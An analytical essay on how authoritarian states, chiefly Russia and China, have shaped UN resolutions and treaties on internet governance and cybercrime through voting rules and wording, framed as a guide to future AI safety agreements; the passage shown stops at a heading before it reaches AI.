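# How authoritarian states shape multilateral technology treaties, and what that predicts for AI

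## How is a treaty made, and which states are called authoritarian here?

A multilateral technology treaty is an agreement among many governments on how states may use, police or regulate a technology such as telephone networks or the internet. For nearly thirty years, Russia, China and the states that vote with them have tried to write state control of information into such agreements and into the UN resolutions used to prepare them. They have done so in the UN General Assembly, in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and in the negotiations on the UN convention against cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. Governments are now discussing international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and officials want an AI safety agreement, a binding agreement to limit, test or monitor the most capable AI systems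 to prevent large-scale harm. Do states that control information at home shape technology treaties to support that control, and would they do the same with AI?

How much a government can shape a treaty depends partly on procedure, because a government that can act alone at one stage may need the support of ninety others at the next.

### From proposal to binding law

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement by which states or international organisations take on legal rights and duties. It may be called a convention, protocol, charter or agreement with no difference in legal effect, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. A UN General Assembly resolution can start treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting text, but it does not bind member states to the rules in that text.

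Starting the treaty process is easy, because any of the UN's 193 member states can propose a draft resolution. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the sponsor normally submits it in writing, early enough for every delegation to have a copy the day before the debate. A defeated proposal cannot return in the same session without a two-thirds vote, but its sponsor can try again the next year. Co-sponsors are useful but not required. Russia had 47 for its 2019 proposal on cybercrime, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019).

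The UN General Assembly gives a mandate to negotiate a treaty by passing a resolution that creates a negotiating committee and defines its subject. For the cybercrime convention, this was *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019), which passed with 79 votes in favour, 60 against and 33 abstentions, while 21 members did not vote. The 60 opponents could not stop the negotiation, and if they had stayed away, the other side would have written the text without them.

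The committee also needs terms of work, which set how many sessions it holds, in which city, who may attend and how it decides. These terms can give a single state considerable power. In May 2021, Britain's delegate complained that the draft terms for the cybercrime committee would let any one government veto the participation of a particular non-governmental organisation. The Assembly replaced that paragraph of the draft by 82 votes to 33, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations press summary *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*.

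Once the committee meets, any delegation can propose wording and object to wording proposed by others. Where the Assembly's rules apply, one delegation can also demand a recorded vote, which puts every government's position on record, or ask for a separate vote on part of a proposal. Whether it can do more depends on the decision rule.

Adoption settles a treaty's wording. At a conference called to write a treaty, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. When governments negotiate inside an organisation, one of its organs usually adopts the text by resolution. Once the text has also been authenticated, meaning established as definitive, no state can change it alone. Adoption does not yet oblige states to carry out the treaty's substantive terms, but the clauses on signature, ratification and entry into force apply immediately,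 according to the United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

Each government then decides whether to join. Signing usually shows that a state intends to join, and a signatory formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. According to United Nations figures, 71 states and the European Union signed the cybercrime convention at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. It stays open for signature until 31 December 2026. Azerbaijan signed in Hanoi and ratified on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. A state that never signed can usually still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

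A majority in the General Assembly can put wording into a treaty over other states' objections, but it cannot make those states ratify. This is the main limit on what a voting bloc can win. The objecting states cannot stop the others from binding themselves to the treaty.

A treaty usually enters into force, meaning that it begins to bind its parties, after a set number of states ratify it. The cybercrime convention does so ninety days after the 40th ratification. Some agreements instead count the economic weight of the states that join. The 1989 terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group required states with at least 80 per cent of the world's copper trade to join. Under such a clause, any state with more than a fifth of the trade can keep the agreement out of force by not joining, which no single state can do when any 40 ratifications are enough.

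Governments can also add to a treaty later through a protocol, a further agreement attached to it. They often use protocols to add specific duties to a general framework, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances did for the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Each state usually decides separately whether to join a protocol. Changing the original treaty is harder, because without an amendment clause every party has to consent. A government that fails to get its wording into the main text can therefore try again in a protocol, if enough others agree to negotiate one.

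### Simple majority, two-thirds and consensus

The General Assembly gives each member one vote and decides most questions by simple majority. Recommendations on peace and security, the admission of new members, budgets and a few other "important questions" need a two-thirds majority, and the Assembly can add categories to this list by simple majority. Both majorities are counted among members "present and voting", meaning those that vote yes or no, so an abstention lowers the number of yes votes a proposal needs.

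Under consensus, the chair declares a text adopted without a vote if no state formally objects. Silence counts as consent, and one objection is enough to block the text. The table gives the numbers for a body of 193 states.

| Rule | Yes votes to adopt, if all 193 vote | Opponents needed to block | Yes votes to adopt, if 60 abstain | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 | 67 | 67 |
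| Two-thirds of those present and voting | 129 | 65 | 89 | 45 |
| Consensus | no objection | 1 | no objection | 1 |

Under a simple majority, a minority can argue, delay and refuse to ratify, but it cannot keep a clause out. Under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of the voters can block a clause, so the majority has to win some of them over with concessions. Consensus gives each state a possible veto, which a government that cares more about the subject than the others do can use to weaken a treaty or prevent it.

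In practice committees mix the rules, and the rule that matters is the one that applies when consensus fails. In May 2021 states disputed that rule for the cybercrime committee. Russia's delegate presented terms under which the committee would seek consensus but also follow the Assembly's rules of procedure, so that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". A simple majority could then have decided matters when consensus failed, and Russia's side could have outvoted any minority. Brazil proposed that the committee decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting, once its officers had determined that every effort at consensus had failed.

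The European Union, Switzerland and the United States backed Brazil's amendment, and China, Cuba and Syria spoke against it. Portugal's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the two-thirds rule would keep one or two states from blocking agreement. The Swiss delegate called it the best compromise between those who wanted consensus and those who wanted a simple majority. The amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions.

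These positions fit the number of votes each side could expect. Seventeen months earlier, Russia's side had won the mandate with 79 of the 139 votes cast, about 57 per cent, which is a comfortable simple majority but well short of two-thirds. Delegates defended their preferences in terms of inclusiveness, precedent and balance, so it is an inference that expected votes motivated them. But it suggests asking, in any forum, how many votes a government expects to have before taking its praise of consensus or majority rule at face value.

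The Assembly then adopted the amended resolution as a whole without a vote, although China had spoken against both amendments that were put to a vote. Adoption without a vote means that no state objected at the end, though some may still disagree with particular paragraphs.

### Governments alone, or governments among others

The process described so far is multilateral, meaning that governments decide among themselves, normally with one vote per state. The ITU works this way. Its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years to elect the leadership, set the budget and revise the resolutions that define the agency's work. It can also amend the agency's two founding treaties. Companies, engineers and civil society groups can attend, but they have no vote, generally do not chair meetings and get few chances to speak in the main sessions, according to the Internet Society's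 *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026).

Most internet governance is multistakeholder, meaning that governments decide together with companies, engineers and civil society. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinates the domain name system that turns web addresses into network addresses. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, and its board makes the decisions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols computers use to exchange data. Anyone can take part, without membership or fees, and networks adopt the results voluntarily. The IETF also works by consensus, but more loosely than diplomats do, since a working group's chair can find rough consensus while some participants still disagree.

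A government that wants international rules on what people may read or post has good reason to prefer the ITU or the General Assembly. Its vote there counts as much as any other state's, and the outcome can become a treaty. At the IETF, its engineers have to persuade other engineers, and nobody has to use the resulting standards.

The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet and is a party to this dispute, wants to keep domain names and protocols out of the ITU's control. It argues that the internet thrived because anyone could take part. The other side also has a respectable case, because one vote per state gives Nepal the same formal weight as the United States, whereas meetings open to everyone favour those who can pay people to attend. So support for a larger UN role is not, by itself, evidence that a government wants to censor.

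### Which states count as authoritarian

An authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power through competitive elections. The most detailed index for identifying such states comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses this index to divide autocracies into closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive, and electoral autocracies, which hold them but without enough freedom of expression and association, or without a free and fair vote. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025.

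China, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea and Syria are in the closed class, and Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Nicaragua are in the electoral class. All nine recur in disputes over technology treaties, and all nine co-sponsored Russia's 2019 resolution. Russia and China are the main authors of proposals. The electoral class is broader than the plain definition because it also contains India, Hungary, Ukraine and Indonesia, where voters have more say over who governs than they do in Russia. "Authoritarian states" here therefore mainly means Russia, China, Iran, Belarus and their partners, not all 92.

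The line between autocracy and democracy is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues put 21 countries in a "grey zone" where measurement error could move them across it, so the true number of autocracies might be anywhere from 84 to 105. Freedom House, an American organisation, draws its lines differently because it rates political rights and civil liberties and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. In early 2026 Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and Ali Khamenei of Iran fell from power, as Freedom House's researchers noted in HeraldNet's *It's a free country* (2026). A leader's removal need not change the regime, but we cannot tell from a classification made at the end of 2025 what these governments will do next.

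Control of information at home is a separate measure, and it may be more relevant to internet treaties. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's yearly survey of online freedom, ranks China, Myanmar and Iran as the worst environments. Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days in 2026. A Russian law of February 2026 allows the security service to shut down connections when the president decrees it. The survey covers only 38 countries this year, after Freedom House paused its work on 34 others, so it cannot be used to classify all UN members.

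V-Dem's classes can, nearly. Matching them to the 2019 vote that gave Russia its cybercrime mandate produces this:

| V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 56 | 5 | 14 |
| Democracies | 17 | 47 | 16 |
| Not rated (mostly very small states) | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Three-quarters of the autocracies that took part voted yes, compared with about a fifth of the democracies, so regime type clearly matters. But the 56 autocracies that voted yes would have lost on their own to the 60 states that voted no. Russia also needed votes from South Africa, Kenya, Jamaica, Nepal and others that V-Dem rates as democracies. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Turkey abstained, and Hungary, Ukraine and Georgia, all autocracies in the 2025 classes, voted against Russia. The comparison is rough because it matches 2019 votes with 2025 classes, and some countries changed class in between.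 Indonesia, which voted yes, entered the autocratic group only recently.

A government's existing views on the internet may be a better predictor. *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018), from the Washington think tank New America, compares an earlier vote, 85 to 55 with 29 abstentions, with the think tank's own grouping of countries by their approach to internet governance. Every state it had placed in the "global and open" camp voted no. The comparison is partly circular, because a UN vote is one way a government shows its approach.

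Many governments side with Russia and China on some digital questions and with the West on others. These swing states decide most of the close votes. Brazil, a democracy, abstained on Russia's mandate in 2019, and in 2021 it wrote the two-thirds rule that China opposed.

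## How did state control of the internet enter UN language?

Russia and China spent two decades trying to get their vocabulary into UN texts before the General Assembly gave Russia its cybercrime mandate in 2019, and they partly succeeded. Western governments accepted by consensus that state sovereignty applies online, in texts that also affirm existing international law and human rights. Wording about harmful content passed only by majority vote. By May 2026, Russia had still not asked the Assembly to vote on the binding convention it wants.

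### What authoritarian governments want from international law

Ginsburg (2020), in *Authoritarian International Law?*, traces the aims of authoritarian governments to their need to survive. Ginsburg assumes that all leaders want to stay in office. Democratic leaders can leave office safely after losing an election, and they have some reason to like treaties that will bind the next government. Authoritarian leaders who lose power may face prison, exile or death, and domestic rivals usually bring them down. Ginsburg therefore expects authoritarian leaders to want cooperation that helps them police opponents, and to avoid public commitments and international courts that might embarrass them.

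Ginsburg's data roughly fit this. Among more than 9,000 bilateral treaties, an authoritarian government was over ten times as likely to have a treaty with a democracy as with another authoritarian government, though he concedes that authoritarian governments may publish fewer of their treaties. Non-democracies brought only three of the 25 contentious cases at the law of the sea tribunal up to 2018.

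He reserves the term "authoritarian international law" for rules and practices designed to extend the survival and reach of authoritarian rule. His main example is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), which China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. Its treaties require members to act against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to hand over someone wanted for a political offence, but newer treaties drop that protection for crimes that a multilateral convention requires both sides to prosecute or extradite. By putting separatism and extremism into such conventions, SCO members removed the protection from each other's dissidents. After the 2009 riots in Urumqi, in western China, Kyrgyzstan detained organisers of an anti-China protest, and Kazakhstan and Russia extradited suspects at China's request.

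Hurd (2020) raises the main objection, arguing that democracies and autocracies both use law to pursue their own goals, though those goals differ, including among democracies. In *Limits of authoritarian international law*, law professor Mallat adds that traditional international law matches the SCO's three categories so closely that Ginsburg has drawn his line in the wrong place.

The UN record supports Hurd's point, since Western governments have also defended rules that suit them and blocked ones that do not. But Ginsburg's definition depends on what a rule does. He accepts that an authoritarian sponsor does not make a rule authoritarian, and that much of what these governments want is the old principle of non-interference. A clause in a UN text can therefore be tested by asking whether it would help a government suppress its opponents. Many of the phrases that Russia and China got adopted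 are too general to meet this test.

### Information security and internet sovereignty

In American usage, cybersecurity means protecting computers and networks. The Russian term, information security, also covers content. Segal noted this difference in 2011 in *China and Information vs. Cyber Security*. In the Russian view, a foreign news campaign that stirs up protest and a virus that shuts down a power station are both attacks on the state.

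The agreement on international information security that SCO governments signed in Yekaterinburg in June 2009 is the clearest statement of the idea in binding law. Its list of main threats includes spreading information harmful to other states' political and social systems, or to their spiritual, moral and cultural life. Its definition of information war covers psychological campaigns to destabilise a society as well as damage to computer systems.

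China's idea, internet sovereignty, concerns who governs the internet. The Chinese government declared in a 2010 white paper that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty. Xi Jinping expanded on this at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, saying that each country may choose its own path of development and model of regulation, and that all countries should take part in governing cyberspace on an equal footing.

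Both doctrines allow the state to control what people read, but they differ in what they require of other governments. China's mostly requires them not to interfere and to move decisions from bodies such as ICANN to governments. Russia's requires a new prohibition, because it treats some things that foreigners say and do online as hostile acts. This may explain why Russia has pushed much harder for a treaty. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) reports that China called Russia's draft convention a "good foundation", but also had a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies removed from a UN report. Painter was the US State Department's senior cyber diplomat until 2017, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

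### From the 1998 resolution to the codes of conduct

In 1998 Russia raised information security in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 53/70, without a vote on 4 December. It imposed no obligations but invited governments to send the Secretary-General their views on information security and on whether international principles would be useful.

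Russia brought the resolution back every year, which kept the item on the agenda with almost no effort. The United States cast the only vote against it from 2005 to 2008, then reversed its position in 2010 (Maurer 2011).

Another UN process had already produced the strongest consensus phrase about state authority. In 2003, at the first World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva, governments declared that "policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States". They repeated it in the Tunis Agenda, adopted at the second summit in 2005. The United States and the European countries agreed to both texts, which also give companies and civil society a role.

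China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan drew on this in the code of conduct they proposed to the UN in September 2011. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, noted at the time that the preamble was full of WSIS language. The four sponsors drafted the code as a possible Assembly resolution, so it would have been voluntary.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011) went well beyond the summit's wording and easily passes Ginsburg's test. States would cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability or their spiritual and cultural environment. People could freely seek and share information only if they complied with national law, so the code would give them very little protection against a government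 that writes the law to silence them.

The United States and others rejected the code because it seemed to deny that existing international law applied, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Governance*. In January 2015 the sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revision. They replaced the clause on curbing information that undermines stability with a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' affairs or undermine their stability. They also accepted that people's offline rights apply online, while stressing the restrictions that human rights law permits. They kept the references to separatism and extremism. Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015) criticised the revised text on human rights grounds.

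The sponsors never put either version to a vote. The softer wording did not win over the Western governments, but the changes show which words the sponsors thought were losing them support.

### What the expert groups agreed

Agreement came from small groups of governmental experts. Each had 15 to 25 members, always including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and needed consensus to issue a report. The first group, in 2004 and 2005, failed to reach consensus. In one dispute, some experts wanted to treat information crossing borders as a matter of national security, while others wanted to discuss only infrastructure.

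The group that reported in 2013 reached a compromise by including the paragraph each side had wanted. Its members agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and the services that run on them). They also agreed that sovereignty, and the "norms and principles that flow from sovereignty", cover how governments behave in this field and give them jurisdiction over infrastructure on their own territory. A third paragraph tied security measures to respect for human rights.

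The wording is narrower than Russia's or China's doctrine. It gives a state jurisdiction over cables, servers and other equipment in its territory, which no government disputed, and it does not mention harmful content.

The 2015 group kept this formula and added eleven voluntary norms (reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report of the Group*, 2021). Under these norms, for example, states should respect human rights online and should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On the code of conduct, the experts only "noted the proposal", according to the report's text on the Cyber Policy Portal. The Assembly called by consensus on all states to be guided by the report.

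The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017. Its members disagreed over how existing law applies, especially whether to name the right of self-defence, the law of armed conflict and countermeasures against an attacker. Cuba's expert objected publicly that such references would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert accused some participants of backing away from law they had already accepted. Both complaints have some merit, since spelling out the law of war helps states with the strongest forces and the best means of tracing an attack, while refusing to spell it out leaves the 2013 sentence with little practical meaning.

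### Two resolutions and a permanent forum

In 2018 Russia and the United States each proposed a successor. Russia's became the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2018), which created a working group open to every UN member. The American resolution set up another small expert group. UNODA's *First Committee resolutions and decisions database*, kept by the UN's disarmament office, gives the final votes:

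| Sponsor | Body proposed | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (resolution 73/27) | Open-ended working group of all states | 119 | 46 | 14 |
| United States (resolution 73/266) | New group of governmental experts | 138 | 12 | 16 |

The sponsors saw the two texts as rivals, but at least 64 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both. A government without a seat in the small groups had an obvious reason to vote for an open group, whatever it thought of Russian doctrine, so the 119 votes are weak evidence of support for state control of content.

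The votes did put some doctrine into UN language, though. The preamble to Russia's text includes a clause on states' right and duty to combat "the dissemination of false or distorted news" that could be seen as interference in other states' affairs. The clause comes from the General Assembly's 1981 declaration against intervention, the first resolution that Russia's text recalls. The preamble also applies a Chinese slogan, the "community of shared future for humankind", to cyberspace. The text's list of rules that states should follow includes a requirement to substantiate accusations against other states. The same list affirms freedom of expression and cites the Human Rights Council's resolutions on the internet, so a government that voted for the text could later quote either the provisions that favour state control or those that protect free expression.

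Both bodies produced consensus reports in 2021, and a second working group ran from then until July 2025. Russia pressed in that group for a binding convention on international information security, for which it had published a first concept in 2011. It presented a new concept in March 2023 and a draft that May, with the support of Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, and circulated an updated version in December 2024.

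Western governments refused to discuss Russia's proposed convention. RUSI's *Avoiding Deadlock Ahead of Future UN Cyber Security Negotiations* describes how most states at the working group's annual negotiation were ready to accept a report, but Russia and its co-sponsors held out because it contained no commitment to discuss the convention. The chair spent the last hours going back and forth between Russia and the United States. Russia had written the consensus rule into the first working group's mandate, and that rule now let a handful of governments keep its convention off the agenda.

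Western states argue, according to Pavlova and colleagues, that existing law already applies, that a new treaty would restrict free expression, that the technology changes too fast and has both civilian and military uses, and that Russia and China would not comply anyway. Russia and Iran reply that voluntary norms provide no way to hold a state to account. André Barrinha, a researcher on cyber diplomacy, told Tech Monitor that sceptics explain the Western refusal by an American interest in keeping leeway to carry out cyber operations without being accused of breaking international law.

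Russia wants the draft's binding rules to prohibit unsubstantiated accusations, particularly as grounds for sanctions. Because governments rarely publish the intelligence behind an accusation, this clause would restrict Russia's accusers more than Russia. That largely explains why Russia is demanding binding rules, even though Ginsburg's theory predicts that authoritarian governments avoid deep commitments.

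In July 2025 the second working group agreed by consensus on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the Assembly endorsed that December. According to Weber (2025), in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*, Germany and its partners had kept the new body from advancing the Russian treaty. He also partly blames the shallow debate on Western governments, which tend to make broad statements. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. It decides by consensus, so opponents of the convention can keep blocking it, and Russia and China can block proposals they oppose.

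The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security spent its first meetings largely on procedure. CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles* reports that in March 2026 Russia, Iran, China and Belarus argued that all states should agree on who leads the two thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, appointed the leaders on her own authority. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, any government can exclude a non-governmental organisation without giving a reason, and governments blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia's delegation again emphasised legally binding agreements at the July plenary. NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, wants the Mechanism to work towards the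 convention. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### The setback of December 2025

Thirty years of repetition do not appear to have moved most governments towards state control. The 20-year review of the WSIS, known as WSIS+20, would have been a natural place for such a shift to show, but its outcome document, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 17 December 2025, confirms that internet governance is multistakeholder. The document also makes the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body. The Forum is an annual meeting at which governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy, and it previously depended on periodic renewals.

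Some governments had wanted a governments-only segment of the Forum. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, the compromise is a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, Rosas (2025) calls the result a significant victory. Rosas works for the Internet Society, which campaigned for it. It is a victory, but a limited one, because the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has no power to make decisions. The outcome document also reaffirms the Tunis Agenda, which contains both the multistakeholder definition of internet governance and the sentence on the sovereign right of states. Saudi Arabia's delegate cited the Tunis Agenda on the role of governments minutes before the document was adopted.

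Several governments then put on record which parts they did not accept. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) includes these positions:

| State | What it objected to |
|---|---|
| Russia | Paragraphs 77, 78 and 119, on "information integrity" and a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| Iran | The human rights section, and paragraphs on gender-based violence and reproductive health |
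| Saudi Arabia | The same gender and health paragraphs, and the term "community networks" |
| United States | Any suggestion of international governance of the internet; references to the Global Digital Compact, the UN's AI panel, disinformation, hate speech, climate and gender |
| Argentina | The 2030 development agenda, the Global Digital Compact, and wording on gender, disinformation and hate speech |
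| Ukraine | The paragraph on unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions |

Russia's objection to "information integrity", a UN term for keeping public information reliable, seems at odds with its own clause on false news. The Russian delegate complained that the concept had been developed without member states' consent. That complaint fits both doctrines, since under each, governments decide which information is harmful.

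The United States distanced itself from more of the text than Russia did, though for different reasons. It backed the multistakeholder model, which it said "preserves sovereignty". The G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that spoke together with China, complained that the text had no clear approach to disinformation. Concern about harmful content therefore extends well beyond authoritarian states, and Russia can appeal to it when it needs votes.

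### What the wording binds states to

None of these texts creates a new obligation. The expert norms are voluntary, the codes never became resolutions, and Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. Iran's delegate called the WSIS+20 document voluntary and non-binding while joining the consensus on it. The sentence on sovereignty does refer to law that binds states independently of the report, but governments disagree about what sovereignty forbids. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty does not in itself prohibit a cyber operation that falls short of unlawful intervention. France and other governments hold that an intrusion can breach sovereignty.

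Repetition could still create law, though more slowly. Unwritten customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as law, and lawyers sometimes cite Assembly resolutions as evidence of that belief. The territorial part of the sovereignty formula has a fair claim to be customary law, given its consensus record, though it added little to what states already accepted. The clause on false news has almost no claim, because forty-six states voted against the resolution that carried it and many of those that voted in favour had other reasons to do so.

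There is little sign that this language has changed what states do. In December 2015, about five months after the norm against damaging critical infrastructure appeared, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. China built its filtering system years before any UN text mentioned sovereignty online, and relies on domestic law to run it.

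Liberal wording has not restrained these governments either. The WSIS+20 document commits states to refrain from internet shutdowns. Iran dissociated itself from the document's human rights section and imposed its long shutdown the following year. The SCO's extraditions after Urumqi are the best evidence that international cooperation changed practice, but in that case each government already wanted what the others were offering.

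## How did Russia get the UN to negotiate a cybercrime treaty?

Russia's convention on information security has never come to a vote, but its proposal for a UN treaty on cybercrime won a negotiating mandate about two years after Russia circulated a full draft. The subject helped, because online fraud hurts governments of every kind. Kiribati's delegate told the General Assembly in 2021 that about half a million dollars his government had sent abroad to pay for a ship never reached the shipbuilder. It also helped that most UN members had not taken part in writing the main treaty against cybercrime, which came from a European organisation.

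### The Budapest Convention and its critics

The Convention on Cybercrime, better known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, began drafting it in 1997. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States also took part in the drafting, according to the Council of Europe.

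States that join the Budapest Convention must make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into a computer system. They must give their police the means to collect electronic evidence, including evidence of other crimes committed by computer. They must also quickly help with each other's investigations. The convention had 68 parties by January 2023, including 23 from outside the Council of Europe, according to *The U.N. Cybercrime Convention Should Not Become a Tool for Political Control* (2023) by Bannelier, a French law professor who observed the UN negotiations.

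Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 and helped prepare the convention, but never signed it. From 2004 its foreign ministry campaigned against Article 32, which concerns data stored abroad. Police who want such data normally have to ask the government of the country where it is stored. Article 32 lets them skip that request if the data is public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes this as unilateral access in its 2024 guide, *Trans-border access to stored computer data under Article 32*.

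Russia's foreign ministry called this a threat to national sovereignty. Alexander Seger, who was the Council of Europe's head of cybercrime in 2023, replies in Just Security that ministers of the G8, which included Russia, had agreed to the provision in Moscow in October 1999. He thinks Russia actually stayed out because most of the convention's parties rejected Russia's ideas about controlling information, and because Russia had little interest in effective cooperation against cybercrime.

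Seger is defending his own organisation's treaty, and the sovereignty complaint has some basis. Article 32 bypasses the other government, and the Council of Europe acknowledged in its guidance on the article that sovereignty concerns persist. But the article applies only between parties, so Russia could avoid it by not joining. The complaint explains why Russia did not join the Budapest Convention, but not why it spent two decades trying to replace it.

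Developing states objected instead to how the convention admits new parties. A state that took no part in drafting it can join only if the Council of Europe invites it and every existing party consents. In the November 2019 debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (2020), Russia's delegate said agreements among "clubs of countries" should give way to open negotiations. Indonesia's delegate said a UN instrument made with the equal participation of all members would have robust support.

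Resentment at being left out does not explain every vote, though. South Africa helped negotiate the Budapest Convention but still sponsored Russia's resolution. Nigeria voted for the resolution in committee and then joined the Budapest Convention, so at least one government saw no need to choose between the two.

### From a failed proposal to a full draft

Russia first pressed hard for a UN cybercrime treaty in April 2010, at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil. It failed, and as a compromise governments set up an expert group to study cybercrime. The group met seven times between 2011 and 2021 without agreeing on whether the world needed a new treaty.

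Meanwhile Russia prepared a coalition. In July 2013 President Vladimir Putin approved a policy on international information security that made a UN convention on "information crime" an official aim. Under the policy, Russian diplomats were to seek support from members of the SCO, from two groups of former Soviet states, and from the BRICS, then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In 2019 China, India, South Africa and most of the former Soviet states in those groups sponsored Russia's resolution.

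Russia presented a complete text, titled *Draft United Nations Convention on Cooperation in Combating Information Crimes*, at a meeting of the UN crime commission in Vienna in May 2017. In October it sent the Secretary-General an amended version, attached to the Russian Federation's *Letter dated 11 October 2017 from the Permanent Representative* (2017). The amended title replaced "information crimes" with "cybercrime", which was closer to Western usage. The sponsors of the code of conduct had similarly softened their wording in 2015.

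Much of the draft was ordinary criminal law. Digital Watch's *Russia to propose a convention on countering cybercrime to the UN*, relying on press reports, lists offences such as illegal access to information, interception, creating malware and violating copyright. The draft also provided for joint investigations, a 24-hour contact centre, and extradition between states without a bilateral treaty. These provisions could help a government pursue fraudsters or critics abroad, depending on which acts the treaty makes crimes.

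### The resolutions of 2018 and 2019

The expert group was not going to recommend a treaty, so Russia went directly to the UN General Assembly. In December 2018 the Assembly adopted Russia's resolution 73/187 by 94 votes to 59, with 33 abstentions. It only asked the Secretary-General to report governments' views on the difficulties they faced with cybercrime, and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The resolution did not mention a convention, but the size of the opposition to a mere report suggests that many governments expected Russia to ask for one next.

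A year later Russia asked for a committee to write a "comprehensive international convention", in what became Resolution 74/247. The sponsors joined in stages, as the committee report of the UN General Assembly records:

| When they joined | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2019 | Russia, Belarus, Cambodia, China, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea, Venezuela |
| By 18 November | Algeria, Angola, Azerbaijan, Bolivia, Burundi, Cuba, Egypt, Eritrea, Iran, Kazakhstan, Laos, Libya, Madagascar, Sudan, Suriname, Syria, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Zimbabwe |
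| Afterwards | Antigua and Barbuda, Armenia, Benin, Cameroon, Central African Republic, Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Guinea, India, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kyrgyzstan, Nauru, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa, Togo, Turkmenistan, Uganda |

That makes 47, counting Russia. Russia's delegate reassured undecided states that the new committee would take existing treaties into account, including the Budapest Convention, and that regional treaties and the UN treaty would strengthen each other. He put the cost below $200,000 and offered Russian help for developing countries to take part. The preamble also listed Russia's information security resolutions back to 1998, which tied the cybercrime treaty to Russia's older information security campaign.

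The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights and crime, approved the text on 18 November by 88 votes to 58, with 34 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 27 December by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions.

Russia's side received 15 fewer votes than it had for the 2018 resolution, probably more because states did not take part than because they changed their minds. The opposing side gained only one vote and the number of abstentions did not change, while 14 fewer states participated. Angola, one of the sponsors, did not vote.

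### Did the West lose for want of an alternative?

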